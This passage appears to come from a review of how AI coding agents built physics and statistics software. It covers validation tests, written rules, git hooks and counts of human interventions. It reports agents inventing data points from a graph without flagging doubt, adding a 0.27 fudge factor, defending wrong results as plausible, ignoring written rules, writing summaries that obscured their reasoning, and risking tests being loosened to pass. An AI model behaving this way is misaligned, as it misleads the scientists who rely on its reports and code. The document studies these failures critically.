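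Limiting cases test the physics more directly. One of them predicts where the $\mu$-distortion from added photons changes sign. Heating a blackbody by a small fraction $\delta$ raises its energy by $4\delta$ and its number of photons by $3\delta$. Added photons can therefore blend into a slightly hotter blackbody if each carries $4/3$ of the average photon energy. That average is 2.70 in units of $x$, so $\mu$ should vanish at

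$$x_0 = \tfrac{4}{3}\times 2.70 = 3.60$$

Unless the plasma absorbs them first, photons below this energy should produce a negative $\mu$ and photons above it a positive one. A program that confuses energy with photon number is unlikely to reproduce this change of sign.

Each of the five bugs breaks at least one rule that a physicist could have written down in advance:

| Rule | Bug it would expose |
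|---|---|
| The Bremsstrahlung coefficient has no units | Extra division by the electron density |
| A blackbody at the electrons' temperature neither gains nor loses photons | Wrong balance of emission and absorption |
| Heat added at redshift 1 million leaves almost no $y$-distortion | Wrong shape for the energy correction |
| Low-frequency photons have the same effect as an equal amount of heat | Absorbed energy returned as a temperature change |
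| A run with no added energy gives $\mu \approx -3\times10^{-9}$ | Cancelled cooling term |

Conservation laws are useful tests of a solver as long as it does not enforce them itself, for example by adding back missing energy after every step. The published version of spectroxide doesn't force the energy to balance, so the remaining error is informative. The error is between 0.01% and 0.2% for added heat and reaches 0.85% for low-frequency photons. Compton scattering alone should preserve the number of photons, and in a run of 200 steps it did so to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

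Another method, manufactured solutions, checks the numerical scheme. The tester picks an arbitrary smooth function, works out the source term that makes it an exact solution of the equation, and runs the program with that source. In the Compton part of spectroxide, halving the grid spacing reduces the error by a factor of four, as it should for this scheme. But if the equation is wrong, the source term contains the same mistake and the test still passes.

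Published results are the closest substitute for a reference code. Baker and colleagues compared complete spectra for added heat with CosmoTherm's public tables at six redshifts, and the typical difference was at most 0.1% of the peak. The results for added photons agreed well by eye with printed curves, but the team found the agreement difficult to measure, so this part of the code has weaker support.

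## Replacing repeated corrections with written rules and automatic checks

A physicist's correction in conversation lasts only for that session, so the agent can repeat the mistake in a later one. Several projects therefore turned corrections into written rules for the agent to read, or into automatic checks that run even if the agent forgets them. The FESOM2 port relied most heavily on both. Its developers, unlike the spectroxide team, had a complete working model to compare it with.

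Koldunov and colleagues moved the model in two stages. Claude Code first translated the 74,000 lines of Fortran into C, then translated the C into C++ using Kokkos, a library that lets one program run on both ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs). Translating the Fortran directly into C++ would have mixed arithmetic mistakes with mistakes in dividing the work among thousands of GPU threads.

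The C stage also removed a source of wrong guesses. FESOM2 has many optional schemes and settings, and the agent often misjudged which ones a given run used. The C version contains only the configuration the team wanted.

### The failed first attempt

Koldunov's earlier attempt at the port failed because small "improvements" to the code accumulated. For example, one simplified how temperature and salinity affect seawater density, which gave the wrong depth for the well-mixed surface layer. Another replaced a lookup table with a formula that returned wrong magnitudes. A third divided by a ratio of volumes where the Fortran multiplies by a ratio of areas, which made the mesh triangles visible in the results. Each change produced plausible output and took weeks to track down.

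For the second attempt, the team told the agent to translate line by line and never to simplify or improve anything. The agent could make only mechanical changes: starting arrays at 0 instead of 1 and storing their entries in a different order, as C does, and passing data to routines explicitly instead of through global variables.

This rule mainly helps with debugging. The Fortran model runs stably at its normal time step, so if the port doesn't, the port is wrong. The spectroxide agent could defend a wrong result by arguing that it was physically reasonable. That argument is irrelevant in a literal translation, because the port must do what the Fortran does. However, a literal translation also copies any errors in the Fortran.

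The rule didn't prevent every simplification. The early C port used a cruder scheme for carrying heat and salt horizontally, which made the water at river mouths too salty or too fresh. It also put all the heat from sunlight into the ocean's top layer, whereas in the Fortran some of it penetrates deeper. This made the surface too warm and the layers below too cold. Comparisons with the Fortran located the cause of both problems, and the agent then ported the original schemes. The team describes the cruder transport scheme as interim, so that simplification may have been deliberate.

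### A constant copied from a comment

The most expensive error was in a single number. To advance the ocean by one time step, FESOM2 combines the current rate of change with the one from the previous step. This is the Adams–Bashforth method, usually written as

$$u^{n+1} = u^n + \Delta t\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{2}+\epsilon\right)F^n - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon\right)F^{n-1}\right]$$

Here $u^n$ is the value of a quantity such as velocity at step $n$, $F^n$ is its rate of change, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. The small offset $\epsilon$ keeps the method stable. The Fortran code uses 0.1, but the port used $10^{-9}$, which is practically zero.

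Without the offset, the method slightly amplifies oscillations. If an oscillation has angular frequency $\omega$, each step multiplies its amplitude by about

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4}(\omega\,\Delta t)^4 \quad (\epsilon = 0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - \epsilon\,(\omega\,\Delta t)^2 \quad (\epsilon = 0.1)$$

The port became unstable in the central Arctic after about 110 model days, and only at the production time step of 1,800 seconds. Near the North Pole, the Earth's rotation makes moving water circle about once every 12 hours. Without friction or the offset, this motion grows over 110 days by about 14% at the 500-second step the team used in early tests, and more than a thousandfold at the production step. With the correct offset, it shrinks by about 0.6% per step. This estimate fits the instability, although a real ocean model has friction and many other processes.

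A short test could not have revealed this error. The search then took several extra sessions because the agent trusted a code comment that gave the wrong value. The team introduced a second rule requiring any statement about a constant in the Fortran to give the file, the line number and the value on that line. Following this rule, the agent read the line itself and found that the comment was wrong.

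The rule resembles the audit that Nguyen proposed for new parameters in CLAX-PT. Compliance with the rule is easier to check, because a reviewer who knows no oceanography can open the file and compare the numbers.

### The validation ladder

The agent ran in a mode that accepts its edits automatically, so the team reviewed plans and finished changes instead of approving each edit. The team also relied on a series of tests, which it calls a validation ladder, to check the C++ version, from single routines up to runs of a year or more. A separate comparison checks the C version against the Fortran.

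| What runs | Compared with | Required agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C model, five simulated years | Fortran model | Similar long-term statistics | Surface temperature differs by 0.006 °C, salinity by 0.002 units |
| One C++ routine on a single thread | The same routine in C | Largest difference of zero | Zero for every routine |
| Whole C++ model on CPUs, one simulated year | C model | Every byte identical | Identical |
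| GPU version, 20 steps with sea ice | C++ model on CPUs | A ceiling for each field | Required before each commit |
| GPU version, one simulated year | C and Fortran models | Similar statistics | Surface temperature bias of 0.0001 °C against C |

The temperature and salinity differences in the first row are typical (root-mean-square) differences between five-year averages. Over the same period, the sea surface cooled by about 0.13 °C in both models, so the difference between them is small compared with their shared drift. Below 700 metres, the team found no statistically significant difference.

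Sea ice speed matched worst, with a correlation of only about 0.92 with the Fortran version. The GPU version's correlation with the C version was 0.9998, so nearly all of the gap arose in the translation from Fortran to C. Small rounding differences may grow into different ice movements, but Koldunov and colleagues don't establish how much of the gap this explains. Two runs of the Fortran model that differ only in rounding would show how much variation to expect from rounding alone.

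To test single routines, the agent kept the C version of each routine in the program when it rewrote the routine in C++. The running model can call both versions on the same data, record the largest difference and continue with the C++ result. Each version has its own copy of the constants, so a mistyped coefficient in the C++ makes the test fail. The test would miss a wrong constant in the C version, because the agent would copy it into the C++. Only the comparison with the Fortran could therefore reveal the problem with the Adams–Bashforth offset.

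The year-long CPU test checks every field in 13 snapshots. The output of the two programs can be required to match byte for byte because the same compiler builds both. Results no longer match exactly when several threads add numbers to the same total, since the order of additions affects the rounding. For those routines the team allows a difference of about $10^{-12}$ per step.

GPUs also round some operations differently. This causes differences of around $10^{-3}$ per step for temperature and $10^{-4}$ for velocity, while a real bug typically causes differences about a thousand times larger. A 20-step run is therefore enough to distinguish a bug from rounding, if the run executes the faulty code.

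One bug shows why this condition matters. The GPU updated the ocean's surface velocity, but a CPU routine still read an old copy. That routine mattered only when sea ice was active, so tests on a small mesh without ice missed the bug for several commits. On the realistic mesh, the error grew to about 0.4, or 400 times the normal level. To find the cause, the team overwrote the CPU copies of four suspected fields with "not a number", a value that spoils any calculation that uses it. Overwriting three of the fields had no effect, but overwriting the velocity caused an immediate failure. The 20-step test with active sea ice then became compulsory before any commit that changed how data moves between CPU and GPU.

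### Finding the cause, and what was left to the experts

A failed year-long run doesn't show where the error is. The agent therefore built tools that compare the two programs piece by piece. One records the state after each of the roughly 17 parts of a time step, and a script reports the first part where their results differ. Other tools switch off the wind, the sea ice or another component, so a few short runs can narrow the search before anyone reads the code.

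Many of the hardest bugs concerned halos. FESOM2 runs on many processors by giving each process one piece of the ocean and a copy of the neighbouring points along its border, called the halo. Fortran loops often update the halo as well, but the agent sometimes wrote loops that covered only the process's own points. The halo values then became outdated, which has no effect when the model runs as a single process.

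In the worst case, two air-sea exchange coefficients were outdated in the halo. Neighbouring processes therefore calculated different wind forces along the same border, and the error spread to the sea level. The model still ran with a time step of 500 seconds but failed at 1,800. The original Fortran version was stable at 1,800 seconds, so the team knew that the fault was in the port. A probe then identified the two coefficients by refreshing a copy of each suspected field and comparing it with the unrefreshed field.

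The paper says that a test requiring identical output for different numbers of processes also catches halo bugs, but it also says that identical output requires a fixed number of processes, because that number affects the order of additions. These claims conflict, so the probe is the more convincing safeguard.

Simple range checks were also useful. One found sea ice seven million metres thick at a point where the air temperature was zero kelvin, which immediately pointed to uninitialised memory. Range checks also catch a problem that comparisons with the reference version can miss. If the agent has not yet written the routine that fills a field, the field stays at zero, and the comparison still passes if the reference version also leaves the field empty at that stage.

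The ocean modellers set the strategy, suggested where to look for causes and recognised subtle physical errors when tests failed without showing the cause. They also decided when to break the translation rule, for example by having the agent design a simpler system for writing output files instead of porting the original. Their knowledge was needed to judge which differences to leave alone. Dividing the mesh differently slightly changes even the original Fortran code's results at a few coastal points, and an agent told that every difference is a bug could spend days trying to fix these.

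Koldunov and colleagues call the project a worked example, not a controlled experiment. The second attempt combined strict rules, an intermediate C version and extensive tests, so its success doesn't show which mattered most. They propose comparing direct and two-stage translation, using several language models and the same tests for both. The port can't yet replace the Fortran model in production, partly because it cannot save its state and resume an interrupted run.

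### Turning corrections into rules in Aether.jl

Ho had no existing program to translate, so the rules for Aether.jl describe how to write code for the project instead of telling the agent to copy an original. Separate documents record design decisions. Loading everything into each session would fill the context window, so a project map of fewer than 150 lines is always loaded, and seven rulebooks, about 300 lines in total, load only when the agent edits the kind of file they cover.

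Work on a module starts with a design session in which nobody writes code. Ho and the agent settle the data layout and how the module connects to the rest of the program. The session ends with a design document, which also lists rejected alternatives so that the agent doesn't propose them again in later sessions. The agent then writes the code in a new session with an empty context, after Ho has approved its plan. If it needs to depart from the design, it has to stop and ask.

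For larger changes, a separate session reviews the code, often using a model from a different company. The reviewer sees only the change, the design document and the rulebooks. This limits the influence of the first agent's reasoning, which had been a problem in spectroxide. A git hook then rejects the commit unless it includes a new log entry with the prompts, the model version and every human intervention.

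At the end of the session, the agent reviews the logged corrections and proposes where to record each lesson. A one-off correction stays in the log. A lesson about a single module goes into its design document, and a mistake that recurs across modules becomes a general rule, subject to Ho's approval. In early sessions, for example, agents repeatedly put slow input checks inside the loop that advances the simulation. Ho reports that a rule restricting such checks to the set-up stage ended the problem.

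Other rules keep agents from weakening the tests. The agent writes the test code, but Ho chooses what each test should establish and approves every tolerance. For accuracy tests, they first measure how quickly the error falls as the grid becomes finer and confirm that the rate agrees with theory. They then set the minimum passing rate just below the measured one. An agent therefore can't make a failing test pass by guessing a looser limit without Ho noticing.

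The project's memory changed in 38 of the 60 sessions. The rules changed in 13 sessions and the design documents in 31, so both changed in six. These figures can't establish Ho's conclusion that the loop improves each subsequent session, because they measure how often someone wrote a lesson down, not whether the mistake stopped. They are also totals for the whole project, as are the figures for how often Ho had to intervene, so neither set shows change from one session to the next.

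The rule about input checks is the only example Ho gives of a mistake that disappeared, so the claim of steady improvement is mostly unsupported. The log has an entry for every session, so someone could test the claim better by counting the corrections by date and noting how many concerned mistakes that an existing rule already covered. Even a clear decline might not be due to the rules, because Ho used several generations of models and later sessions could build on finished modules.

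### Rules that the agent overlooks

Written rules are especially attractive in projects whose developers already have to document their work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, TMAP8, which simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion power plant. Idaho National Laboratory develops TMAP8 under NQA-1, a quality standard for the nuclear industry.

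The team put its requirements for agents into an AGENTS.md file. Among other things, the agent has to ask for the number of a documented task before it starts, and developers have to disclose how they used AI. A person other than the developer must review every contribution, and a review by another agent doesn't count.

The team tried these rules on two new comparisons with published experiments. In the first, Claude Code modelled the release of tritium from an irradiated ceramic. Radiation creates defects that trap tritium, and heating the ceramic repairs them, which sets the tritium free. The equation for the trapped concentration $C_T$ therefore needs a loss term proportional to $C_T$:

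$$\frac{dC_T}{dt} = (\text{trapping}) - (\text{escape from traps}) - k\,C_T$$

Here $k$ is the rate at which heating removes the defects. The published description of the model omitted the last term, and so did the agent. As a result, the program kept too much tritium in the ceramic and did not respond properly to defect repair. Human review and extensive testing found the omission, which the automated checks alone had missed.

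A rule to follow the source closely cannot prevent this kind of error. The FESOM2 team could rely on literal copying because its source was a working program that researchers had tested for years, whereas a printed equation can contain an omission that nobody has noticed. Requiring the agent to cite an equation number wouldn't have helped either. A check that the trapped tritium never exceeds the capacity of the remaining traps might have caught the error, but someone would have had to think of adding it.

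The second comparison concerned deuterium, another form of hydrogen, in tungsten with a thin oxide layer. The developer asked Codex to read the measurements off a published graph. Codex ignored some data points and invented others, without expressing any doubt, so the developer had to redo the work by hand. If the invented points had gone into a test, the agent could have adjusted the model to fit data that nobody had measured.

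In long sessions, the agents also neglected clear instructions in AGENTS.md. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend git hooks for requirements that allow no exceptions. For example, a hook can add the session log to every commit, even if the agent forgets. Ho's hook for log entries works on the same principle.

A hook can guarantee that a log exists but not that it is accurate. Bhave and colleagues found that AI-written summaries of the sessions shortened or obscured the account of how the agent reached its decisions. Complete logs avoid this problem but take up a lot of space. CLAX-PT and spectroxide both lost transcripts that could have settled questions about their development.

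### Rewrites of statistical software

A complete reference also matters outside physics. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, collects eight projects, mostly from biology. In the project that needed the least supervision, an agent made a DNA-sequencing simulator about 31% faster. The new version's output had to match the original's byte for byte, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

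In another project, GPT-5.2 rewrote bayesm, a package for statistical models of consumer choice, in Rust. The agent could compare each function's results with those of the original package. It needed almost no human help to reproduce the existing features, and often the only prompt was "continue". The developers then asked for two extensions, for which there was no full reference, and the agent got both wrong at first.

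One extension added a faster sampling method to explore which parameter values fit the data. The method should take large steps for parameters the data leave uncertain and small steps for those the data determine precisely. Each step's scale should be proportional to the variance $s^2$, the square of the parameter's uncertainty, but the agent's code used $1/s^2$.

The first tests passed because all their parameters had similar uncertainties. The wrong scale therefore differed from the right one by roughly the same factor for every parameter, and the program's automatic step-size adjustment cancelled that factor. In another model, one parameter was about nine times as uncertain as the others. Its steps should have had a scale 81 times as large as theirs, but the code made the scale 81 times smaller. The sampler barely moved in that direction and failed the standard convergence tests. Testing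 a simulation code only at its fiducial point can miss errors in the same way.

A calibration test later exposed a separate bug in how the sampler constructs its path. The developers draw a "true" parameter value at random from the range the model assumes, simulate data with it, and let the program estimate it. They record where the true value ranks among the program's samples. After 500 to 1,000 repetitions, every rank should be about equally common, but with the bug some ranks appeared too often. Earlier comparisons of average values had missed the bug because it biased a different quantity. The test needs no reference code because the developers already know the true values.

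The other extension reimplemented a method that lets preferences depend on people's characteristics in more complicated ways. The averages for 11 of the 14 coefficients were outside the tolerance, even though the predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original program. The original adjusts one of its settings separately for each coefficient, but the agent had used a single fixed number instead, the same kind of simplification that ruined the first FESOM2 attempt.

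A faulty automatic check can also mislead the agent. In a project on synthetic genome data, a test reported an imbalance that did not exist, and the agent changed the program to correct it. Li and colleagues therefore want humans to review the tests as carefully as the code, especially since agents often help write both.

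## How often humans stepped in, and what the counts measure

Of the five main projects, only CLAX-PT and Aether.jl have published counts of how often a human stepped in. By Nguyen's count, the agent resolved two thirds of the documented issues in CLAX-PT without help. Ho accepted the agent's work without correction in one third of the sessions on Aether.jl. These figures don't show that either agent was more capable, because the first is a share of issues, the second is a share of sessions, and the two physicists supervised in very different ways.

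### Recounting the events in CLAX-PT

Nguyen's abstract divides the 15 supervision events into ten autonomous fixes, two human-accelerated fixes and three that needed a physicist's judgment. But in an appendix that lists the events one by one, eleven are labelled autonomous, two human-accelerated and two as needing the physicist's judgment.

The appendix counts ten instead of eleven because it puts row 12, a change to a test, in a separate category. The ten include row 13, in which the agent introduced the fudge factor of 0.27, which was a mistake and not a fix. The label is still accurate, because the agent did this without help.

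The human side of the count has a similar problem. The paper lists three acts that required the physicist: redesigning the redshift-space calculation, rejecting the fudge factor, and identifying the correct damping formula. The last two come from the same exchange and share row 14. The total still comes to 15 only because counting row 14 twice offsets the omission of the test change.

Counting every row once can also produce the headline figures, if the test change is treated as autonomous and rows 13 to 15 as the three events that needed a human. However, neither the paper's list of human acts nor the appendix's tally divides the events this way.

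| Way of counting | Autonomous | Human-accelerated | Needed human judgment | Separate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Labels on the rows | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Tally in the appendix | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Test change dropped, rows 13 and 14 merged | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 |

Nguyen considers any total from 13 to 15 defensible. The strictest count has nine autonomous fixes out of 13, or 69%, compared with 67% for ten out of 15. The recount affects how to interpret the percentage more than the percentage itself, because the appendix lists the project's best-known failure among its ten successes.

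The two human-accelerated fixes also make the count less certain. One is the error in the $b_4$ term, but the other is the stray factor of $h^3$ according to the text and a set of wrong coefficients according to the table. If the physicist helped with all three errors, the strict count falls to eight out of 13 (62%). If the agent would have found all three alone, it rises to 11 out of 13 (85%).

Rows 10 and 14 may also describe the same fault. In row 10, the tree-level part of one quadrupole used an isotropic component, which sounds like the fault behind the fudge factor. Both rows date from 9 April 2026, but the table labels row 10 autonomous. If the faults are the same, the strict count becomes eight out of 12.

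The list also deliberately excludes typos in test scripts and known shortcuts that nobody treated as bugs, such as an integral that reduces accuracy by about 0.1%. It stops at version 0.1.0, so it omits later fixes, including corrections to errors in the derivatives. Nobody has classified those later fixes by human input.

### How reliable the labels are

All the labels, including the one for the domain hint, depend on Nguyen's recollection of who proposed each fix. Thirteen of the 15 rows are rated only medium confidence. The two rated high are the introduction of the fudge factor and its rejection.

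A second pass rebuilt the table from the same log without seeing the first version. The two passes agreed on the type of error in all 15 rows and on the level of human input in 12. That sounds reassuring, but two passes that label most rows autonomous will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The published table has 11 autonomous labels. The passes disagreed over whether the two human-accelerated rows were autonomous, so if the published labels come from the first pass, the second had 13 autonomous labels. Chance alone would then produce about 64% agreement, and

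$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.64}{1 - 0.64} \approx 0.44$$

which is moderate at best, and very imprecise with only 15 rows. On the same assumption, a reader of the log would find no sign that the physicist had helped with either human-accelerated fix. That whole category would depend on memory.

Nguyen describes the second pass as a documented review by the agent and says it does not replace a comparison between independent human raters.

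A request in a parallel Codex session supports the claim that the idea for the redesign came from the physicist. The day before the redesign, Nguyen had asked that session to compute the multipoles over a set of angles, which is how the redesigned code works. The request also suggests that the physicist may have supplied more than the table's label "domain hint" implies. Elsewhere the paper says that the physicist proposed the redesign itself, including the numerical integration over angle. The agent did less if it was given the design than if it worked the design out from a physics concept.

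### Sixty sessions of Aether.jl

Ho's figures come from log entries written during the work, so they depend less on memory. Ho accepted the agent's work as delivered in 20 of the 60 sessions, steered or overruled the agent at the design stage in 12, and corrected or redirected it during code review in 27. Ho reverted all the work from the remaining session after it had entered the code.

Of the 40 sessions with human intervention, 13 were mainly about software architecture, 12 about physics and numerical methods, six about GPU portability and parallel scaling, and nine about naming, documentation and scope.

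Many of the architectural corrections concerned unnecessarily complicated code. In one case the agent proposed a dynamic task scheduler, which decides during a run which task to do next. Every time step in Aether.jl runs the same stages in the same order, so a fixed sequence was enough. The agent also proposed heavy object-oriented frameworks, although Julia is built around a different way of organising code.

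In another example, the agent tried to make Aether.jl's dust calculations run faster on a GPU. Aether.jl treats each size of dust grain as a separate fluid, and the agent merged the loops over these fluids. The speed of such loops depends mainly on how quickly data arrives from memory. Merging them brought no speedup and made the code harder to compare with the equations. Ho thinks agents over-complicate scientific code because they are trained mostly on general-purpose software, but the project did not test this explanation.

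These proposals would not necessarily have produced wrong numbers. Nguyen's list has no category for code that works but is needlessly complicated, so a similar correction in CLAX-PT would probably not have counted as an event. In Aether.jl, 22 of the 40 sessions with interventions were about architecture, naming, documentation or scope. The other 18, which make up 30% of all sessions, were about physics, numerics or GPU work. If only those 18 counted, 70% of sessions would have no correction, which is close to the figure for CLAX-PT. The match is partly luck, because a session mainly about one subject can include corrections on others, and bad architecture can also give wrong results.

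"Accepted as delivered" covers only what happened after Ho had settled the design and approved a plan, so work with this label still involved human input. The table also counts sessions rather than corrections, so a session in which Ho renamed one variable counts the same as one in which Ho found ten mistakes.

### Comparing issues with sessions

Two thirds of issues and one third of sessions can describe the same agent. Suppose the agent resolves each issue alone with probability 2/3, and the outcome of one issue says nothing about the next. A session with $n$ issues then needs no human with probability

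$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

At the success rate reported for CLAX-PT, an agent would have a 67% chance of getting through a session with one issue without help. If success on each issue is independent, the chance falls to 44% for two issues, 30% for three and 20% for four. If a typical session contained two or three issues, the agent would get through about a third of its sessions without help.

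Issues in one session are rarely independent. The first two bugs in CLAX-PT both concerned how the same matrix was stored, and an agent that can fix one can probably fix the other. If the agent always fixed either all three issues in a session or none of them, the session would need no human 67% of the time instead of 30%. The actual figure would lie between the two, and Ho does not report how many issues a session contained.

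The calculation shows that the percentages are compatible, but the projects still differ when CLAX-PT is also counted by session. Nguyen's text and table together describe three possible hints about magnitudes, one general prompt, one domain hint and one rejection. Even if all six fell in different sessions, about 90% of the 57 sessions on CLAX-PT would have had no recorded intervention, compared with 33% on Aether.jl.

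Supervision style explains much of this gap. Ho reviewed every session's work before accepting it, while Nguyen deliberately stayed away until several sessions had passed without progress. Physicists find more to correct when they check more often, so a low number of interventions can mean either that the agent made few mistakes or that the physicist rarely checked its work.

Both samples are also small. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ cases, its limits are

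$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Ten issues out of 15 give an interval from about 42% to 85%, and 20 sessions out of 60 give one from 23% to 46%. If the labels are uncertain too, the range for CLAX-PT grows further. The interval for eight fixes out of 13 starts at about 36%, and the one for 11 out of 13 ends at about 96%.

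Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the cases as independent draws from a large pool of similar cases, but each project had only one supervisor and one program. Another hundred sessions with the same physicist would narrow the interval further without showing what would happen under a different physicist.

### One issue that took 33 sessions

Event counts give every issue the same weight. In CLAX-PT, the agent resolved nine issues within the first 24 sessions and then spent 33 sessions on the redshift-space multipoles. That problem was one of the 15 events (7%) but took 58% of the sessions.

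Session counts are also an uneven measure of time, partly because some sessions ran in parallel. The dates in Nguyen's table place the 33 sessions on the stalled problem between 4 and 8 April, which is at most five of the project's 12 work days. The problem therefore took up more than half of the agent's sessions but probably less than half of the calendar time.

The stalled problem may have taken little of the physicist's time, though it probably had the highest computing cost of any part of the project. Nguyen may have spent only minutes on the general prompt and the domain hint, plus however long it took to read the log and work out what was wrong.

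A measure of autonomy based on time would also be misleading. The agent worked almost entirely alone during the 33 sessions, which would raise its score even though nearly all of that work was wasted. Time spent without supervision is evidence of an agent's ability only if the result is also correct.

### What the records leave out

None of these counts measures the hours people spent. The FESOM2 team reports days on which somebody saved a change, Ho reports sessions, and Nguyen reports sessions and work days. A work day could mean eight hours at the screen or a few messages between meetings. Baker and colleagues report 21 hours for the first version of spectroxide, but this is the time the agent was active.

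The CLAX-PT record also omits the cost of running the model, which Nguyen could not reconstruct without the lost transcripts. Recording a running total at the end of each session would have preserved it. Such costs can be substantial. The compiler project's bill was just under $20,000, but that work was too different from CLAX-PT for a comparison.

A list of documented errors also doesn't directly show how many remain. Two people could roughly estimate that number by reviewing the same version separately. Suppose one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 40% of the first reviewer's errors. If that rate holds for all errors, the eight are 40% of the total, so the total is 20. Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so about six remain.

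This method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, but some are harder, such as the faulty cooling term in spectroxide, which the reviewing agents also missed. Errors that every reviewer tends to miss make the estimate too low.

Baker and colleagues chose five bugs to illustrate errors that passed every test and that a human caught. These bugs can't be used to calculate the agent's success rate, because the team did not set out to record every bug, and the result would depend on which ones were included. The agent would score zero out of five on this list, but five out of ten if the five faults it reported in its own early audit were added.

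Human mistakes are almost absent from the records. Nguyen observed no case in which the physicist's intuition was wrong or slower than the agent's own approach, and attributes this to selection bias, because the physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck and so had little chance of interrupting work that was going well. Nguyen suggests a study in which independent judges assess both the physicist's and the agent's decisions. Similarly, Ho's table shows how often Ho overruled the agent's design, but nobody built the rejected designs to see whether they would have been better.

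Whole projects can also go unrecorded. The failed first attempt to port FESOM2 is on record only because Koldunov and colleagues describe it briefly in their paper about the successful second attempt. A team that gave up after one failure would probably have published nothing. Within Aether.jl, the git hook checks only commits, so a session that ended without a commit could more easily have been left out of the log.

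The published projects may also have given the agent more freedom than usual. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma writes that many scientists still direct agents step by step in conversation. Such work involves far more human input per task, but it seldom produces a countable record.

Combining the five projects would not solve these problems, because the projects share people and tools. For example, Nguyen collaborated on CLAX before building CLAX-PT, so habits and expectations probably carried over along with the code. A weakness that appears in several projects may also be specific to Claude Code or its models.

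### Claims about time saved

Several teams believe the agent saved them a great deal of time. They are probably right, but their figures are estimates, because nobody built the same program without an agent for comparison.

Baker and colleagues say that the agent reduced "a multi-month development effort to weeks". They documented two days of autonomous work and about three weeks of intensive supervision, but the multi-month figure is their own estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. The comparison also depends on when the work is considered finished. The journal received the paper on 8 May 2026 and accepted it on 2 November. Between those dates, the team ran a further validation campaign, the referee reviewed the paper, and the parity suite was added, so the work of getting the program right continued after submission.

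Koldunov and colleagues write that the FESOM2 port took "a matter of weeks", compared with the years of specialist work that moving ocean models to GPUs has usually taken. The 17 days with commits support their figure of weeks, but the port covers only the code that one configuration uses, about 74,000 of the model's 269,000 lines of Fortran. The 17 days also exclude the failed first attempt, and a group starting without that experience might need longer.

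The FESOM2 team has firmer evidence on a smaller task, getting the finished program to run on three other supercomputers. Each move took less than a day. The machine with AMD processors required only one code change, replacing a condition that had restricted a faster way of handling data to NVIDIA hardware. It is still hard to divide the credit between the agent and Kokkos, which the team had chosen to make such moves easy.

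Ho built Aether.jl in about two months and notes that a production simulation code has traditionally taken a research group several years. The older codes are not quite equivalent. Aether.jl uses cells of a single size, for example, while many established codes can use smaller cells where the gas must be simulated in more detail. Ho could also draw on decades of published methods and test problems, whereas the developers of the first such codes had to invent their own.

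A fair test would randomly assign physicists to build comparable modules with or without an agent, and record their hours until the code passes the same independent tests. It would also have to count time spent reviewing code and dealing with errors found later. Otherwise a team could appear faster by leaving more of the checking to its users.

### Follow-up fixes in general software

None of the physics projects has a human baseline. A physicist writing CLAX-PT by hand would also have mixed up units and misread a matrix, but nobody knows how often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides a human baseline for ordinary software. It measures how often changes to popular open-source projects needed a fix after they were merged (accepted into the project).

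The researchers searched for later fixes in the same project that were merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. Many of these fixes concerned something else, so two people labelled a sample of 50 pairs by whether the later change corrected the earlier one. They agreed on 45 pairs, with a kappa of 0.77. A language model then labelled the rest. When one of the researchers checked fixes it had identified, 90% were genuine.

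| Merged changes by | Number | Followed by a verified fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 2,012 | 74 | 3.68% |
| Humans | 4,063 | 95 | 2.34% |

The difference is about 13 fixes per 1,000 changes. Some projects need more fixes than others, whoever writes the code, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents and humans within the same projects. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The interval excludes equal odds, but the gap could be slight or large.

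These percentages are far below the share of sessions that needed correction in Aether.jl, mainly because they count problems found after a change was accepted, while Ho's 27 corrections came earlier, during review. The closest counterpart in Ho's table is the one session (1.7% of the total) whose work was merged and later reverted. With so few sessions, the interval around that figure runs from about 0.3% to 9%, which includes the rates for both agents and humans in the larger study. Reverting a whole session is also more drastic than fixing one bug.

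A low rate of follow-up fixes, like the counts in physics, partly reflects how carefully people look for errors. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which 61.4% of agents' proposed changes had no recorded human review. The rate leaves out any error that nobody notices within 30 days, and an error as small as the missing cooling term in spectroxide could go unnoticed for much longer.

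The agent that wrote the original change opened the fix in 69.6% of cases, and humans opened it in 27.4%. The data show whose account submitted the fix but not who noticed the problem, so the first figure is not a rate of autonomous fixes. If a developer spotted a wrong result and told the agent to repair it, the fix would count as the agent's own, although in Nguyen's terms it would be human-accelerated.

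When two agent changes to the same project touched a similar number of files, a change that took ten times as many commits as the other had about six times the odds of needing a fix later. If the same holds for simulation codes, a physicist with limited time should first review the parts that took the agent many commits for the number of files changed, even if those parts now pass their tests.

The study provides little evidence about Claude Code, the agent that all five physics projects used. Only 63 of Claude Code's merged changes could be followed for the full 30 days, and two of them needed a verified fix. The agents' changes also date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the release of the Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models used for most of the physics codes.

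## Whether more capable models need less supervision

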